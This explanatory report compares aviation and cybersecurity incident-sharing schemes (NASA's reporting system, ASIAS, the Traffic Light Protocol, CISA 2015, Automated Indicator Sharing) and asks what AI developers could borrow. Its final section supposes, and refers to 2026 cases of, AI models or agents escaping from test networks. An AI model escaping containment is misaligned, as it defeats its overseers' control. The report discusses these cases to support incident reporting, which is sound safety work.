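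NASA argues that people speak freely because they report to NASA instead of to an employer or the regulator. However, it expected about 85% of a year's aviation reports (107,100 of 126,000) to come through airlines, which collect reports from their staff and forward them. Most reports therefore reach an employer first. Direct confidential reporting may matter most to the people who file the other 15%, including private pilots with no airline to report to.

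NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents these reports prevented, but it credits them with contributing to specific changes, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from non-essential activities during critical stages of a flight. The evidence that the confidentiality rules work is stronger than the evidence that the alerts do. People have kept reporting for fifty years, and the FAA wrote in 2021 that confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management.

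### Airlines pool flight data through a neutral host

In 2007, the FAA and the aviation industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to combine written reports with flight recorder data and other sources. The recorder data can reveal problems that crews missed or did not report. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, hosts the data.

Suppose an airline's recorders show that its aircraft come in too fast on 12 of every 1,000 landings. MITRE removes identifying details, combines the figure with other airlines' figures, and tells the airline that the norm is 8 per 1,000. The airline learns that it has a problem, and crew reports may help explain why, but it doesn't learn which airline does best.

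ASIAS allows its data to be used only to find, monitor and reduce safety problems across the whole system, and rules out punitive use. Its published principles don't expressly ban comparing named airlines, but they leave little room for it, because each airline owns the data it submits, other members can't access that data directly, and the benchmarks compare an airline only with an anonymous norm. An airline can't use ASIAS to advertise itself as safer than a rival, so airlines can join without giving competitors that advantage.

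Passengers can't use the data to choose an airline either. An airline that wants to copy the best performer has to identify it another way, such as at the programme's meetings, where members can discuss their experience in person.

### Sector sharing centres and the Traffic Light Protocol

Cybersecurity companies and their customers need to warn each other quickly, because an attacker can use the same trick on a second victim within minutes. Many American companies share warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, each of which serves one sector, such as banking or health care. The federal government began encouraging these centres in 1998.

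A bank that receives an email carrying new malware, for instance, can send the sender's address and a digital fingerprint of the malicious file to its sector's information-sharing centre. The centre's staff can pass both to other banks without naming the first one. The other banks can then block the email, and customers needn't learn which bank received it.

A sender may also want to control how widely a warning is shared. The Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by an international association of incident response teams called FIRST, lets senders do this with a label on each message. The examples in this table are invented.

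| Marking | Who may receive the message | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | A hospital tells five people on a call that intruders are still in its network |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A bank describes a hole in its payment software that it hasn't yet fixed |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | A security company receives signs of an attack that its customers should look for |
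| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | An energy company describes a fake invoice that criminals are sending to power stations |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A software maker announces a flaw and its fix |

Senders choose a marking for each message, so a cautious member can mark everything red without stopping others from using green. In Underdal's terms, the protocol doesn't require everyone to agree on one level of openness.

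The markings aren't legally binding on their own, though a contract can require members to respect them. They also control only who reads a message, so a company that legitimately receives a rival's warning could still mention it in a sales pitch. The Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses is meant to prevent this.

### Why companies hold back

A marking cannot make a company send a warning. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analysed the incentive to withhold information in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their model, companies choose how much to spend on security. Sharing lets each company reach a given level of security at lower cost, so companies spend less and can end up either more or less secure. Without some further incentive to share, each company tries to benefit from the others' spending while keeping its own findings to itself.

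A simplified example shows why. Suppose companies A and B each have an expected loss of $100 million divided by their "effective" security spending in millions of dollars. A company's effective spending is its own spending plus, if the other company shares, half of what the other spends. Each company wants to minimize its spending plus expected losses, which it does when its effective spending is $10 million. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

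| | A spends | B spends | A's total cost | B's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Both share | 6.7 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Only A shares | 10 | 5 | 20 | 15 |

Both companies do better if both share than if neither does. But if A shares, B can save another $1.7 million by not sharing. A then has to spend more on its own security, which gives it more findings to pass to B. A gains nothing from being the only one to share, so it has no reason to continue, and both companies may return to $20 million.

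The example assumes that B's silence has no consequences. If the companies deal with each other for years, A can stop sharing until B contributes. But B can claim to have found nothing, and A can't easily tell whether that is true. B also has more reason to help if an attacker could use A's network to reach B's.

### The American law on sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). This protection is meant to encourage sharing by making it less risky, but sharing remains voluntary, and companies can still free-ride as Gordon and colleagues described.

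Congress gave the law a ten-year term, and it expired on 30 September 2025. It remained lapsed until 12 November, when Congress extended it to the end of January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*. Congress later extended it to 11 December 2026.

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a longer renewal. He will support one only if it includes an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which has little to do with companies warning each other about malware. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the law with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials and had angered Paul over content moderation.

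Supporters have also tried to extend the law through a defence bill. The House of Representatives passed the bill, which would extend the law through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. On 3 December, the Senate's majority leader took a first step towards a vote on a package that might include the bill, but negotiators hadn't settled the text (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). At that point, the law was still due to expire within days.

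Repeated expiry dates seem to have affected newcomers more than established members. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting or expanding their sharing. This is one practitioner's impression, but it is plausible because companies that already share have working relationships and lawyers who have approved them.

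### How one agency's exit emptied a federal programme

In 2016, the US government created Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that distributes indicators of attacks, such as the internet address of a server that sends malware, in a form that computers can read. The Record reported in 2024 that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had found that the number of participants fell from 304 to 135 between 2020 and 2022, and the number of shared indicators fell by 93%.

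The inspector general partly blamed the agency running the service for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants. But an unnamed federal agency had also stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a follow-up by the same office, gives yearly totals for indicators and defensive measures combined, which help separate the two explanations.

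| Year | Items shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The agency that left had shared about 9 million items, which accounts for roughly 80% of the fall in volume between 2020 and 2022 and nearly all of the fall in 2022 alone. In 2021, the number of participants halved but the volume dropped by only 18%. Poor recruitment may explain why the service lost so many members, but it doesn't explain most of the fall in volume.

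The recovery in 2024 was just as lopsided. A private cybersecurity platform joined that March and added more than 4 million items to each of two collections, one for federal agencies and one for all participants. Without it, the year's total would have been at most about 2.3 million. If the platform sent the same items to both collections, the total counts them twice.

Volume is a poor measure of success because even a million outdated addresses may protect nobody. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied. Those 10 found the service useful, but people who value a service are probably more likely to respond.

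Federal agencies, too, restrict what they share. Some share only within government or with the sector they oversee, according to a Mondaq summary of a report by inspectors general, and classified material is hard to convert into a form that companies are allowed to see.

The aviation and cybersecurity schemes give quite different answers to the six questions.

| Question | NASA's reporting system | ASIAS | Automated Indicator Sharing |
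|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Incidents and hazards, but not crimes or accidents | Safety problems that affect the whole system | Signs of cyberattacks, and defences against them |
| Who takes part? | Anyone involved in aviation | Airlines, manufacturers, government and employee groups | Agencies, companies and foreign partners that sign its terms |
| What access do they get? | Analysts read the report and may phone the sender | MITRE analyses the data, and members can't open each other's | An automatic feed |
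| Who keeps the data? | NASA destroys the originals and keeps de-identified records | Each member owns what it submits | Participants receive copies, and federal agencies follow privacy guidelines |
| Who sees the results? | The public, and anyone able to fix the hazard | Members and safety teams | Participants, depending on the collection |
| How can a member leave? | Stop reporting | Stop submitting data | Stop sharing, as the federal agency did |

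### What AI developers could borrow

De-identification would be much harder in AI than in aviation. An airline captain is one of thousands, but the Frontier Model Forum has only six members. Suppose an anonymous report describes an unreleased model escaping from a particular contractor's test network. If only two developers were using that network at the time, outsiders would have two suspects, and the developer whose model did not escape would know it was the other's.

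Averages like those ASIAS produces would also reveal more about each developer when fewer contribute. If six developers pool their figures and the average is 5 escapes per million test runs, a developer that had 2 can work out that the other five averaged 5.6. If only two contribute and the average is the same, it can work out that the other had exactly 8.

A neutral host could reduce the problem by asking every developer to check whether its test network can reach the internet, without revealing that anything had escaped. Such a request would have suited the 2026 breaches that came from one contractor's faulty test environment. It is less useful for lessons about people, such as why staff ignored an alarm for a month, because the details that make them instructive also tend to identify the company.

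Aviation's protection for people who report incidents would be hard to copy in AI. The FAA can promise not to punish a pilot because it would impose the penalty itself. An AI developer might face a state attorney general, private plaintiffs and foreign regulators, and no single agency can make that promise on behalf of them all. Congress could protect reports more broadly, as it did for cyber threats, but American legislation wouldn't bind a European regulator.

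Reports to NASA also come from individuals, whereas most proposals for AI concern reports by companies. A confidential channel for engineers could pick up problems that a developer's management had missed or preferred not to report. Its host would have to be especially careful with details that could identify the engineer, since perhaps only twenty people at the company would know about a given failure.

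Rivalry is probably the largest difference between aviation and AI. Airlines compete on price and routes, and a crash can frighten passengers away from all airlines. An airline gives away no valuable secret when its pilot admits to misreading a sign, but a report that an AI agent broke out of a secure network also gives rivals valuable information about what the model can do.

Rivalry weakens the incentive to share, as the example of A and B can show. Suppose every dollar that one company saves costs the other 50 cents in lost business. If both share, the benefit to each falls from $3.3 million to about $1.7 million. If A shares alone, it loses $2.5 million instead of breaking even, because it has helped a competitor save $5 million.

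AI also has no settled definition of an incident. A voluntary scheme can start without one, since NASA's accepts any event that someone thinks is worth reporting. Legal protection needs a more precise definition. The FAA's rules depend on the difference between an incident and an accident, and the 2015 law protects information about cyber threats. As DHS OIG summarises the law, a cyber threat indicator describes "malicious reconnaissance" to gather technical information about a threat or vulnerability. An agent that escapes from a test on its own does not fit that description or the Frontier Model Forum's definition of a threat.

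Daniel thinks the law's existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but wants Congress to add subjects such as distillation attacks. The House bill would add a definition of AI to the law, but companies would still need to know which AI system failures they could safely report.
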